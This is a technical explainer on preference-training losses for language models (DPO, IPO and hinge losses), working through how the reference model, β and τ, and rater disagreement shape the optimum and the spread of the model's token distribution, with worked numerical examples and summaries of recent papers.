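# DPO, IPO and hinge losses: how regularisation in preference training shapes a language model's token distribution

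## Preference pairs, reference models and measures of spread

Preference training comes late in the making of a language model. A developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, records which is better, and adjusts the model so that the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. Several loss functions do this directly from a fixed set of pairs. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) applies a logistic loss to each pair, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) applies a squared loss with a finite target, and hinge losses such as SLiC-HF (Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback) fall to zero once the two answers are far enough apart. All of these losses move probability between tokens, and the trained model may spread its probability more widely or more narrowly than before, depending in part on the loss and on what keeps the model close to its starting point.

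### From logits to the probability of a response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. At each position the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

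Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit is 2 higher than another's, the first token is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Because the probabilities add up to 1, a training step that lowers one token's probability must raise that of at least one other token, even if that other token appears in no training example.

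The model produces a response one token at a time, each conditioned on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole response is therefore a product over its tokens, as Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log π(y|x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

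where x is the prompt, y the response and y_t its t-th token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A 200-token response whose tokens each had probability 0.5 would have a log-probability of about −139 nats, which is a probability near 10⁻⁶⁰. Any particular long answer is that improbable, good or bad, so preference losses work with ratios of probabilities.

### Pairs and the reference model

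Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers to prompts, using minus the log-probability of each answer token as the loss. Preference data also include answers to avoid. Each preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, where the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose".

Developers obtain such pairs in different ways. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a model for business use, describes generating two answers per prompt at different sampling temperatures and having people rate both. Cohere discards ties. If the better answer falls short of the top rating, the annotator improves it, and the improved version can also be used in a pair. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model family, the developers generated answers with 24 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion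 parameters. Another model scored each answer from one to five on four qualities, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became the pair. Answers in this second kind of pair come largely from other models, so the model in training may give one or both a low probability from the start, and that low starting probability affects where training moves probability.

Offline training uses a fixed set of preference pairs. Online methods sample new responses from the current model during training and have a judge or a reward model compare them.

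The losses measure change against a reference model, π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the model from which preference training starts. Because the copy never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities for every pair before the first update and then discard the copy, as *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) did. When preference training has several stages, the reference often changes between them. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained a model on one preference objective after another and used the model at the start of each stage as that stage's reference. A model trained this way can stay close to its reference in every stage and still end up far from the original model, so the paper used the original model as the fixed point of comparison for evaluation.

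### Expected reward minus a penalty for distance

The role of the reference model comes from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There the developer first trains a reward model, which gives a response a score R(x, y), and then looks for the model that maximises

J(π) = E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of the model's own responses. The second is a penalty equal to the strength parameter β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the current model π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as those probabilities diverge.

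A toy case shows how β affects spread. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the rewards are 1 and 0. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the first answer. Moving to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 raises the expected reward by 0.4 and the divergence penalty by 0.37β, which is a net gain at β = 1 but a net loss at β = 2. The best probability for the first answer is 0.62 at β = 2, 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99995 at β = 0.1. Besides guarding against flaws in the reward, the penalty therefore preserves some of the reference model's variety, though little of it when β is small.

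The divergence is an average over responses sampled from the model. An offline data set typically holds two responses per prompt, and the model may be unlikely to write either. Offline losses use the log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) at those two responses instead of computing the average, so they do not directly constrain the probability of any other response.

### The log-ratio gap

All the losses in their reference-based forms depend on one quantity, the log-ratio gap:

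ρ = log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

with the prompt left out for brevity. At the start of training π equals π_ref, so ρ is zero. It grows when the preferred response gains on the rejected one, compared with where the two stood in the reference model.

The gap does not determine whether either response became more or less probable. If the preferred response gains 2 nats and the rejected one loses 12, ρ is 14. If the preferred response loses 10 nats and the rejected one loses 24, ρ is also 14, but the preferred response is about 22,000 times less probable than before. *Thomson* (2026), a report on models trained further on legal and business text, gives this as a reason for adding an SFT term to the preference loss, since both probabilities can fall while the objective improves. A fall in the preferred response's probability while the preference loss improves is usually called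 likelihood displacement.

A large gap between two responses is compatible with next-token distributions that have hardly moved. A gap of 14 nats means that the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one have risen by a factor of e¹⁴, about 1.2 million. If both responses are 200 tokens long, however, that gap averages 0.07 nats per position. Even if the whole gap came from a rise in the preferred response's probability, a typical token in it would become only 7 per cent more probable, for example from 0.50 to about 0.54.

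The same gap could also come from one large change, because 0.07 is only an average. The whole 14 nats could come from a single position, where a token of the rejected response falls from a probability of 0.5 to about 0.0000004. These cases can't be distinguished by the gap alone, so the spread of probability over tokens has to be measured separately.

Many developers divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its response before taking the difference. *Thomson* justifies this by noting that a sum over tokens grows with length, so length can affect the comparison regardless of the quality of the answers. The division also changes the meaning of β. For two 200-token responses, a length-normalised loss with β = 5 acts on the gap exactly as a summed loss with β = 0.025 would. When the lengths differ, no single conversion exists. If a preferred response of 100 tokens gains 5 nats and a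 rejected one of 400 tokens loses 20, the rejected response accounts for four fifths of the summed gap of 25 nats, even though both changed by 0.05 nats per token.

### What "spread" can mean

Token entropy, H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, measures the uncertainty of the model's next-token distribution in bits, where p_i is the probability of token i and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely.

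Researchers often measure spread over only the most likely next tokens. Top-k entropy is the entropy over the k most likely tokens, and top-k mass is their total probability. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tracked both with k = 10 in *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They describe the ten probabilities as a distribution, which suggests rescaling them to sum to 1, but their formula omits that step. They also give the maximum entropy as 1, whereas ten equal probabilities give log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The rises and falls in their curves are therefore safer to use than the absolute levels.

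The two head measures can move in the same direction or in opposite directions. The table below uses k = 3 and a vocabulary of 103 tokens, with the remaining probability divided equally among the other 100. Top-3 entropy is calculated after rescaling the three probabilities to sum to 1. The rescaling does not affect whether the entropy rises or falls from its starting value in any of the cases shown.

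| Next-token distribution | Three most likely tokens | Top-3 mass | Top-3 entropy (bits) | Token entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.65 |
| Flattened | 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.80 | 1.48 | 3.23 |
| Leaking | 0.70, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 2.67 |
| Sharpened | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

In the flattened case, top-3 entropy rises and top-3 mass falls, because the leading tokens have become more equal and the tail has gained probability. In the leaking case, both fall. The most likely token keeps its probability of 0.70, but the next most likely tokens lose most of theirs to a hundred tokens that the model almost never chose before. The leaking model's token entropy rises by a full bit, and it picks a token from outside the top three 22 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the sharpened model. Judged by top-3 entropy alone,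 however, it would appear more certain than before and nearly indistinguishable from the sharpened model.

All of these describe one position in one text. Diversity across outputs is a property of finished answers, and covers both how much answers to the same prompt differ and how much answers to different prompts differ. Shi and colleagues use top-10 entropy, which takes little compute, as a proxy for the first. For the second, they count distinct n-grams (runs of one to five tokens) across the model's outputs and correct for length, a measure called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD).

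Counting distinct word sequences measures variety of wording, but answers can be worded differently and still have the same content. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, added three measures of content. SBERT distance is the average distance between answers after a separate model has turned them into vectors. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers, and the third measure uses a classifier to detect whether answers contradict one another. They drew 16 answers per prompt from checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released every stage of training. Between the base model and the two finished 7-billion-parameter models, Think and Instruct, the average SBERT distance fell from 0.32 to 0.12 and 0.11 respectively, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8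 for both. EAD, which counts distinct word sequences, held steady or rose. On creative writing, Think's answers became more varied in wording but more similar in meaning, with EAD rising from 0.23 to 0.80 and SBERT distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

Those totals cover SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning together. The DPO stage removed 4 per cent of the base model's semantic diversity in Think and 23 per cent in Instruct. However, Think had already lost 62 per cent in SFT, which left less for DPO to remove, and the two models trained on different data. A drop in diversity after a DPO stage is therefore weak evidence about the DPO loss itself. Sampling temperature also affects the diversity of answers. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which divides the logits by 0.6 before the softmax and so concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Two models with different token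 entropies can produce similarly varied answers when both are sampled at a low temperature.

### Offline losses in current model training

Cohere's engineers tried all three kinds of loss. According to *Command A*, IPO and DPO performed about equally when they trained the model's safety specialist, while SLiC gave a worse balance between refusing too much and refusing too little. They used IPO for the safety specialist, with a strength parameter (usually written τ) of 0.03, and DPO for the multilingual specialist, with β = 0.2. These values can't be compared to judge which training was stronger, because they belong to different losses. For general instruction following, the engineers preferred their own method, Self-improving Robust Preference Optimisation.

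Other training pipelines mostly use DPO or a close variant. *Olmo 3* (2025) places DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning, and reports that reinforcement learning improves the model more after DPO than directly after SFT. *Thomson* has two DPO stages before reinforcement learning, the second with texts of up to 64,000 tokens. It has no separate SFT stage because plain SFT quickly damaged the model's general abilities. *EngGPT2* (2026) follows SFT with a variant of the DPO loss. OpenAI offers DPO to customers as a service, which the experiments in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used to train GPT-4.1 mini at values of β from 0.05 to 2.

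Some developers now use online training after the offline stage or instead of it. *Ministral 3* (2026) uses online DPO as its final training stage. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 first went through offline DPO on 245,898 pairs, with a length-normalised loss and β = 25, and then through online DPO with β = 0.1. If the online loss sums over tokens, this drop in β is smaller than it looks, because the two settings are equivalent for 250-token responses. The 8-billion-parameter model had only online DPO. In a side experiment that started from its SFT checkpoint, offline DPO changed the score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, from 80.2 to 80.0, while online DPO raised it to 86.1. The larger model still needed the offline stage, because online DPO alone had made its answers short and brittle.

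## Direct Preference Optimisation and its logistic loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a few lines of algebra turn the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback into a loss on preference pairs that needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. The derivation matters here because it changes the form of the KL penalty.

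### From the penalised objective to a loss on pairs

For a single prompt, the objective is an average over responses drawn from the current model:

J(π) = E[R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

Now take the reference model and multiply each response's probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The normaliser Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) over all responses, and it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With this definition the objective becomes

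J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best model for that reward. One extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues therefore solved the equation for the reward instead:

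R(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

They call β times the log-ratio the implicit reward. Any model defines one once a reference model and a β are given.

The next ingredient connects rewards to people's choices. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, assumes that every response has a hidden score, and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

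P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(R(x, y_1) − R(x, y_2)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 1.39 gives 80 per cent. This is a strong assumption because it excludes, for example, cycles in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains is β times the log-ratio gap. The model's predicted probability that a rater prefers y_w is σ(βρ), and DPO minimises minus the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs:

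L_DPO = −log σ(βρ) = log(1 + e^(−βρ))

At the start of training ρ is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69.

Writing the reward as a log-ratio does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among rewards that differ only in this way, exactly one equals β times a log-ratio, provided the reference model gives every response a probability above zero.

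### A weight that shrinks but never reaches zero

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

∇L_DPO = −β σ(−βρ) [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

The reference model is frozen, so it contributes nothing to the bracket. A training step against this gradient pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. The weight σ(−βρ) sets the size of the push. It equals the probability that the model's implicit reward gives to the opposite label, so it is large for pairs that the model ranks wrongly and small for pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. (An appendix to the 2023 paper swaps the two responses inside the sigmoid, which would make the weight grow with the gap. The formula in the main text is the correct one.)

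| Gap ρ (nats) | Weight, β = 1 | β × weight, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.1 | β × weight, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.38 | 0.038 |
| 13.9 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.0067 | 0.00067 |

A smaller β gives each pair less weight in the gradient at first, but that weight falls more slowly as the gap grows. Beyond a gap of about 3 nats, the weight is larger at β = 0.1 than at β = 1. Once the gap is large, each further 0.69/β nats halves the weight. It never reaches zero at a finite gap, so a consistently labelled pair keeps pushing the gap wider.

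The constant factor β in front of the weight matters less than the table suggests. Rafailov and colleagues trained with RMSprop, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients and so largely cancels a constant factor. It does not cancel the differences in weight between pairs, which also depend on β. At β = 1, a pair with a gap of 5 has about one seventy-fifth of the weight of a pair with no gap. At β = 0.1, it has about three quarters.

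In the 2023 experiments, a version of the loss without the weight could make the model produce degenerate text. But because the weight depends only on the gap, it does not prevent likelihood displacement.

### Where the KL term went

The DPO loss does not explicitly compute a KL divergence. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published computes the loss from β and the log-probabilities of the paired responses under the two models. The KL penalty is present only through ρ, which measures change from the reference model, and β, which determines how large a gap corresponds to a given strength of preference.

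For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, each with a probability of one third under the reference model, and a data set might compare only the first two. Trained models with probabilities (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and (0.08, 0.02, 0.9) both have a gap of log 4, so their DPO losses are identical, but their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.16 and 0.72 nats. The original objective would penalise the second model by an extra 0.57β, which only a higher reward for the third response could offset.

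Although DPO is derived from a KL-regularised problem, the trained model need not stay near the reference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that any model is the KL-regularised optimum for its own implicit reward, as long as the reference gives nonzero probability to every response the model can produce. A model that has collapsed onto a single answer is therefore also an optimum, for a more extreme reward. The KL penalty limits how far the model moves only if something limits the reward, and in DPO that limit has to come from the labels or the training procedure.

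The early evidence on drift was encouraging. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using values of β from 0.05 to 5, and measured the KL divergence separately during evaluation. At every level of divergence, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even when PPO had access to the true reward. The SFT model had written four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, and the training set contained all six possible pairs from each set of four. This data suited DPO because the comparisons covered the kind of text that the model was likely to produce.

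Hu, He and Wipf (2024) proved in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO and the penalised objective can have different solutions when anything restricts training, such as early stopping, weight decay or the network's limited capacity. In their simulation with three responses, the solutions coincided without weight decay and differed more as weight decay increased. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) then tried two losses in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that do not rely on DPO's derivation. One adds an explicit divergence from the reference model, estimated on responses sampled from that model. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on dialogue data, both losses had higher win rates than DPO, as judged by GPT-4. Win rates measure answer quality and are only indirect evidence of how widely the model spreads its probability.

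### The optimum for an 80 per cent preference

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and 80 per cent of raters prefer the first. Let ρ be the gap in favour of the first response. For the 20 per cent of labels that go the other way, the gap is −ρ, so the average loss is

−0.8 log σ(βρ) − 0.2 log σ(−βρ)

Its slope is −0.8β σ(−βρ) + 0.2β σ(βρ), which is zero when σ(βρ) = 0.8. The optimum is therefore

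ρ = log(4)/β

The table gives the result for four values of β. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. The entropy is over the two responses and starts at 1 bit. If each response is a single token, this entropy is also the token entropy.

| β | Optimal gap ρ (nats) | Probability of the preferred response | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
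| 1 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | 0.999999 | 0.00002 |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' split, but at β = 0.1 it almost never gives the answer that a fifth of them preferred, even though it was trained on all of their labels and reached the exact minimum of the loss.

The dissenting labels stop the gap ρ from growing indefinitely, but they fix only the product βρ, so the gap still depends on β. An 80 per cent preference fixes the reward difference at log 4, which is divided by β to give the difference in log-probability. With a uniform reference, the odds of the preferred response are therefore 4^(1/β), which is 4 to 1 at β = 1 and about a million to 1 at β = 0.1. The DPO optimum is then the same as a model that matches the raters' choice frequencies exactly and is sampled at a temperature of β. Even a 60 per cent preference gives the favoured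 response a probability of 0.98 at β = 0.1, so label noise keeps the distribution broad only if β is large enough.

When the reference is not uniform, its odds multiply the result, and entropy can move in either direction. If the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of only 0.01, the optimum at β = 1 is 0.039, and entropy rises from 0.08 to 0.24 bits. If the reference model already gives it 0.8, matching the raters exactly, the optimum at β = 1 is 0.94, and entropy drops from 0.72 to 0.32 bits, so DPO narrows a distribution that needed no correction. Hu and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild assumptions about the data, any loss built on the gap that improves the model where the reference is poor must also move it away from the best distribution where the reference was already right.

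They also proved that as β approaches zero, the DPO optimum gives all its probability to the single most preferred response, even when every comparison has some dissenting labels. To check this, they simulated three responses with preference shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training with a strength parameter of 0.00001 gave all the probability to the first. A value that small is unrealistic, but the collapse is nearly complete at much larger values. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the formula above gives the first response 99.9 per cent of the probability, and entropy is 0.01 bits, compared with 1.30 bits at β = 1.

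For long responses, the effect on any single token can be much smaller, because the gap is a sum over many positions. The calculation also requires many labels for each comparison, or many similar comparisons that the network treats alike. Most data sets have one label per pair, so every recorded preference is unanimous and the loss has no finite optimum, a problem that motivated IPO.

### When the optimum is unique

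Real prompts have more than two possible answers, which makes it less obvious that the loss has a single solution. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) studied a prompt with any finite number of responses, each with some chance of entering a comparison. They showed that the expected DPO loss is strictly convex in the implicit rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them, which leaves the model unchanged. A strictly convex function has at most one minimum, but it may have none, as with e^(−x), which keeps falling as x grows. For the loss to have a minimum at finite reward gaps, raters must also disagree, and it is enough that each response sometimes beats each of the others.

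At this optimum, the model's predicted win rate for each response, averaged over the opponents in the data, equals its actual win rate. The average depends on which opponents the data contain. Chen and colleagues proved that the optimum is independent of the sampling only if people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

With the same raters and loss, the DPO optimum can change greatly depending on how often each pair appears in the data. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer C to A, and the reference model is uniform. If all three pairs appear equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons, and DPO leaves the model at the uniform reference, which has the maximum entropy of 1.58 bits. If C hardly ever appears, the optimum at β = 0.1 makes A about 58 times as probable as B.

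More data of the same kind would not remove this dependence. Chen and colleagues also found that, when preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry, sampling rare responses slightly more often shrinks a weighted average of the gaps if the gaps are already large. Pairs drawn mostly from a model's most probable answers therefore tend to produce a more concentrated optimum, and they observed this pattern in experiments under wider conditions than the proof covers.

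Uniqueness also requires that the comparisons link all the responses. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) represents each response as a point in a graph and each compared pair as a line, and the condition is that the graph is connected. If raters compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, the loss determines the gap within each pair but not the balance between the pairs. Many models then reach the same minimum loss, and which one training produces depends on the starting point and the optimiser. For models that are linear in fixed features, the equivalent condition is that the differences between paired responses cover every direction that the model can learn. The paper assumes a unique optimum in the general case.

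A data set with one pair per prompt is far from meeting the graph condition. Each prompt's graph has only one line, and nearly every possible response lies outside it. A trained network still assigns those responses definite probabilities, because all prompts and responses share its parameters, but the way the network generalises determines these probabilities, not the minimum of the loss.

### The maximum-margin limit

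When the network can rank every pair in the data set correctly, the DPO loss has no finite minimum, but theory can describe the direction in which training moves the parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the standard theorem for linear classifiers, which comes from older work on classification. If some boundary separates the two classes, gradient descent on a loss with an exponential tail makes the parameters grow without limit, while their direction settles on the maximum-margin boundary, the one that lies as far as possible from the closest examples. DPO's logistic loss has such a tail, since log(1 + e^(−βρ)) is close to e^(−βρ) for large gaps.

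Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, applied the theorem to preference training. They approximated the network as linear in its parameters around the starting point, so that βρ for each pair is the dot product of the parameter change and the fixed vector β(∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)). If some parameter change makes βρ positive for every pair, the direction of the parameter change during training converges to the one that maximises the smallest βρ for a given length. The pairs with the smallest βρ, called support pairs, alone determine this direction.

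In the linear approximation, β does not affect the limiting direction of training on separable pairs, because it multiplies every pair's vector equally. It can still change the path and speed of training. In the 80 per cent example, by contrast, β determined the endpoint.

Sasaki and Sato looked for signs of the limit in real training by adding up each pair's weight σ(−βρ) over all steps. On 1,000 pairs, the 10 per cent of pairs with the most accumulated weight held 11.75 per cent of the total after one epoch of training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, barely more than an even split would give, and 52 per cent after three epochs. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 11 to 44 per cent. The much smaller GPT-2 models needed 1,000 epochs to reach 40 to 44 per cent. A developer who trains for a single epoch is therefore far from the limit, and in a large model the linear approximation may fail before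 training reaches it.

They also found that 91 to 95 per cent of the entries in a pair's gradient vector were close to zero, compared with 4 to 20 per cent for SFT. They attribute this to the preferred and rejected responses sharing many tokens, whose gradients cancel in the subtraction. The cancellation is exact for a shared opening, because both the tokens and their context are the same. DPO therefore changes the next-token distributions in that opening only through the parameters they share with later positions.

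## Identity Preference Optimisation and its squared loss

IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, whose minimum is at a finite log-ratio gap that the developer chooses. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposed IPO to fix a fault in DPO. When all the labels for a pair agree, no value of β keeps DPO's optimum near the reference model.

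### Unanimous labels and the missing reward model

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a preference reaches 1 only when the difference in reward is infinite. If every rater prefers y_w, the best-fitting rewards are therefore infinitely far apart. Dividing this difference by β leaves it infinite, so the rejected response gets zero probability whether β is 0.1 or 100.

The recorded labels for a pair of responses are often unanimous, even though people seldom agree completely on which is better. If 80 per cent of people prefer one response, three raters chosen at random will all pick it 51 per cent of the time, and five will all pick it 33 per cent of the time. Most data sets have only one label per pair, so they can't show any disagreement about it.

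Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on the same Bradley–Terry model but suffers less from this problem, which Azar and colleagues attribute to underfitting. A separately trained reward model gives finite rewards even when the labels are unanimous, and developers usually regularise it, which also limits the differences between rewards. Suppose the difference is 3. With a uniform reference, the preferred response then gets a probability of 0.95 at β = 1 and 0.65 at β = 5, so β still controls how far the model moves from the reference. DPO has no separate reward model that could underfit in this way. Early stopping can limit the gap instead, but the model's distance from the reference then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β.

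### From preference probabilities to a finite target

The derivation of IPO starts from a more general objective. Let μ be the distribution that supplies the responses for comparison, and let Ψ be any function that never decreases as its input rises from 0 to 1. The objective is

J_Ψ(π) = E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y comes from the model π and y′ from μ. If preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, the choice Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) turns each preference probability back into a difference in reward, and the optimum is the same as DPO's. This Ψ has no upper limit. It also gives great weight to small changes near certainty: a rise in the preference probability from 99 to 99.33 per cent counts as much as a rise from 50 to 60 per cent.

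Azar and colleagues chose the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which gave the method its name. The first term of the objective is then simply the probability that a response from the model beats a response from μ. Write w(y) for the average win rate of response y against responses from μ. The optimum has the same form as before, with the win rate in place of the reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/τ) / Z

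Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the optimum can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), however strongly the labels agree. This limit is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1, 2.7 at τ = 1 and 1.1 at τ = 10.

As with DPO, nobody can compute Z for a language model, but it cancels when one response is compared with another. For every pair, the optimum satisfies

ρ(y, y′) = [w(y) − w(y′)]/τ

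where ρ(y, y′) is the log-ratio gap with y in the place of the preferred response. Finding the optimum now means solving all these equations at once. Squaring the difference between the two sides and averaging over pairs drawn from μ turns this into a loss, which is zero at π*. The loss is quadratic in the logits of the responses, and Azar and colleagues prove that it has no other minimum if μ and the reference model cover the same responses.

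The win rates are unknown, so IPO replaces them with labels. The target for a pair becomes 1/τ if the rater preferred y and 0 if the rater preferred y′. This changes the target for a single pair, because a label concerns one opponent while a win rate averages over many, but over the whole distribution the two losses differ only by a constant. The proof relies on ρ splitting into one term for each response and on both responses being drawn independently from μ.

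Each recorded preference counts twice, once in each order. In the order (y_w, y_l) the target is 1/τ, and in the reverse order it is 0. The average of the two squared errors is

½(ρ − 1/τ)² + ½ρ² = (ρ − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

The last term is constant, which leaves the IPO loss:

L_IPO = (ρ − 1/(2τ))²

The IPO loss has a slope of −1/τ with respect to the gap ρ at the start of training. The slope rises linearly to zero at ρ = 1/(2τ) and becomes positive beyond that point, so training narrows the gap when it grows too wide. DPO's gradient never changes sign on a consistently labelled pair.

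Many real data sets violate the assumption of independent draws. The pairs for Apertus 1.5, for example, consist of the best and the worst of many candidates. On such data, the loss still pulls each gap towards 1/(2τ), but its minimum may not match the win-rate formula.

### Two responses

Suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference model and μ both give each a probability of 1/2, and every rater prefers the first. By convention, a response beats itself half the time, so the first response has a win rate of 3/4 against μ and the second has a win rate of 1/4. At the optimum, the log-probability gap between them is therefore 1/(2τ), and the preferred response has a probability of σ(1/(2τ)).

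| Loss | Optimal gap (nats) | Probability of the preferred response | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, τ = 10 | 0.05 | 0.512 | 0.9995 |
| IPO, τ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.956 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.058 |
| DPO, any β | infinite | 1 | 0 |

IPO's finite target preserves variety only if τ is large enough. The entropy is always above zero, but at τ = 0.1 it is about a seventeenth of its starting value of 1 bit.

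The two losses also have different optima when raters disagree. If a share p of raters prefers the first response, the optimum is ρ = (p − 0.5)/τ for IPO and ρ = log(p/(1 − p))/β for DPO.

| Raters who prefer the first response | DPO: optimal gap × β | IPO: optimal gap × τ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 |

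As agreement rises from 80 to 100 per cent, IPO's gap grows by two thirds, while DPO's grows without limit. An unlucky sample of labels therefore distorts the model much less under IPO.

In exchange, IPO gives up calibration. With a uniform reference, DPO at β = 1 reproduces any split among the raters. IPO would need τ = 0.25 to reproduce a 60 per cent preference, 0.22 for an 80 per cent preference and 0.11 for a 99 per cent preference, so no single value of τ reproduces all three.

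IPO also changes a reference model that is already good, because the proof by Hu and colleagues covers IPO as well as DPO. If the reference gives the first response a probability of 0.8, matching the raters, IPO at τ = 1 raises that probability to 0.84 and lowers entropy from 0.72 to 0.63 bits, a smaller drop than DPO's at β = 1.

### Simulations with three and four responses

Azar and colleagues checked these predictions on small problems with no prompt. Their model was a softmax over three logits. They trained it with the Adam optimiser for 18,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, on batches of nine pairs drawn with replacement, and ran each setting with 10 random seeds.

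In the first data set, response a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, once each. DPO converged on a alone at every strength tested, while IPO kept some probability on the other responses when τ was large. With a uniform reference, the win rates of a, b and c are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. The formula then gives exact optimal IPO probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at τ = 1, with an entropy of 1.53 bits out of a possible 1.58. At τ = 0.1 the probabilities are 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001, and the entropy is 0.23 bits.

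No pair in this example is exactly at the target of 1/(2τ). If a led b and b led c by that amount, a would lead c by twice the target. The squared loss is smallest when neighbouring responses are 1/(3τ) apart, which puts a and c 2/(3τ) apart.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, reran this problem with six losses and reached the same conclusion about DPO and IPO. They noted that real preferences are almost never unanimous, so the logistic loss can behave reasonably in practice. The simulation also ran far longer, relative to the size of the problem, than a typical language-model run. Adam, like RMSprop, lets the logits keep moving even when DPO's gradient is tiny. The result is therefore good evidence about where each loss ends up, but not about how far one epoch of training moves the model.

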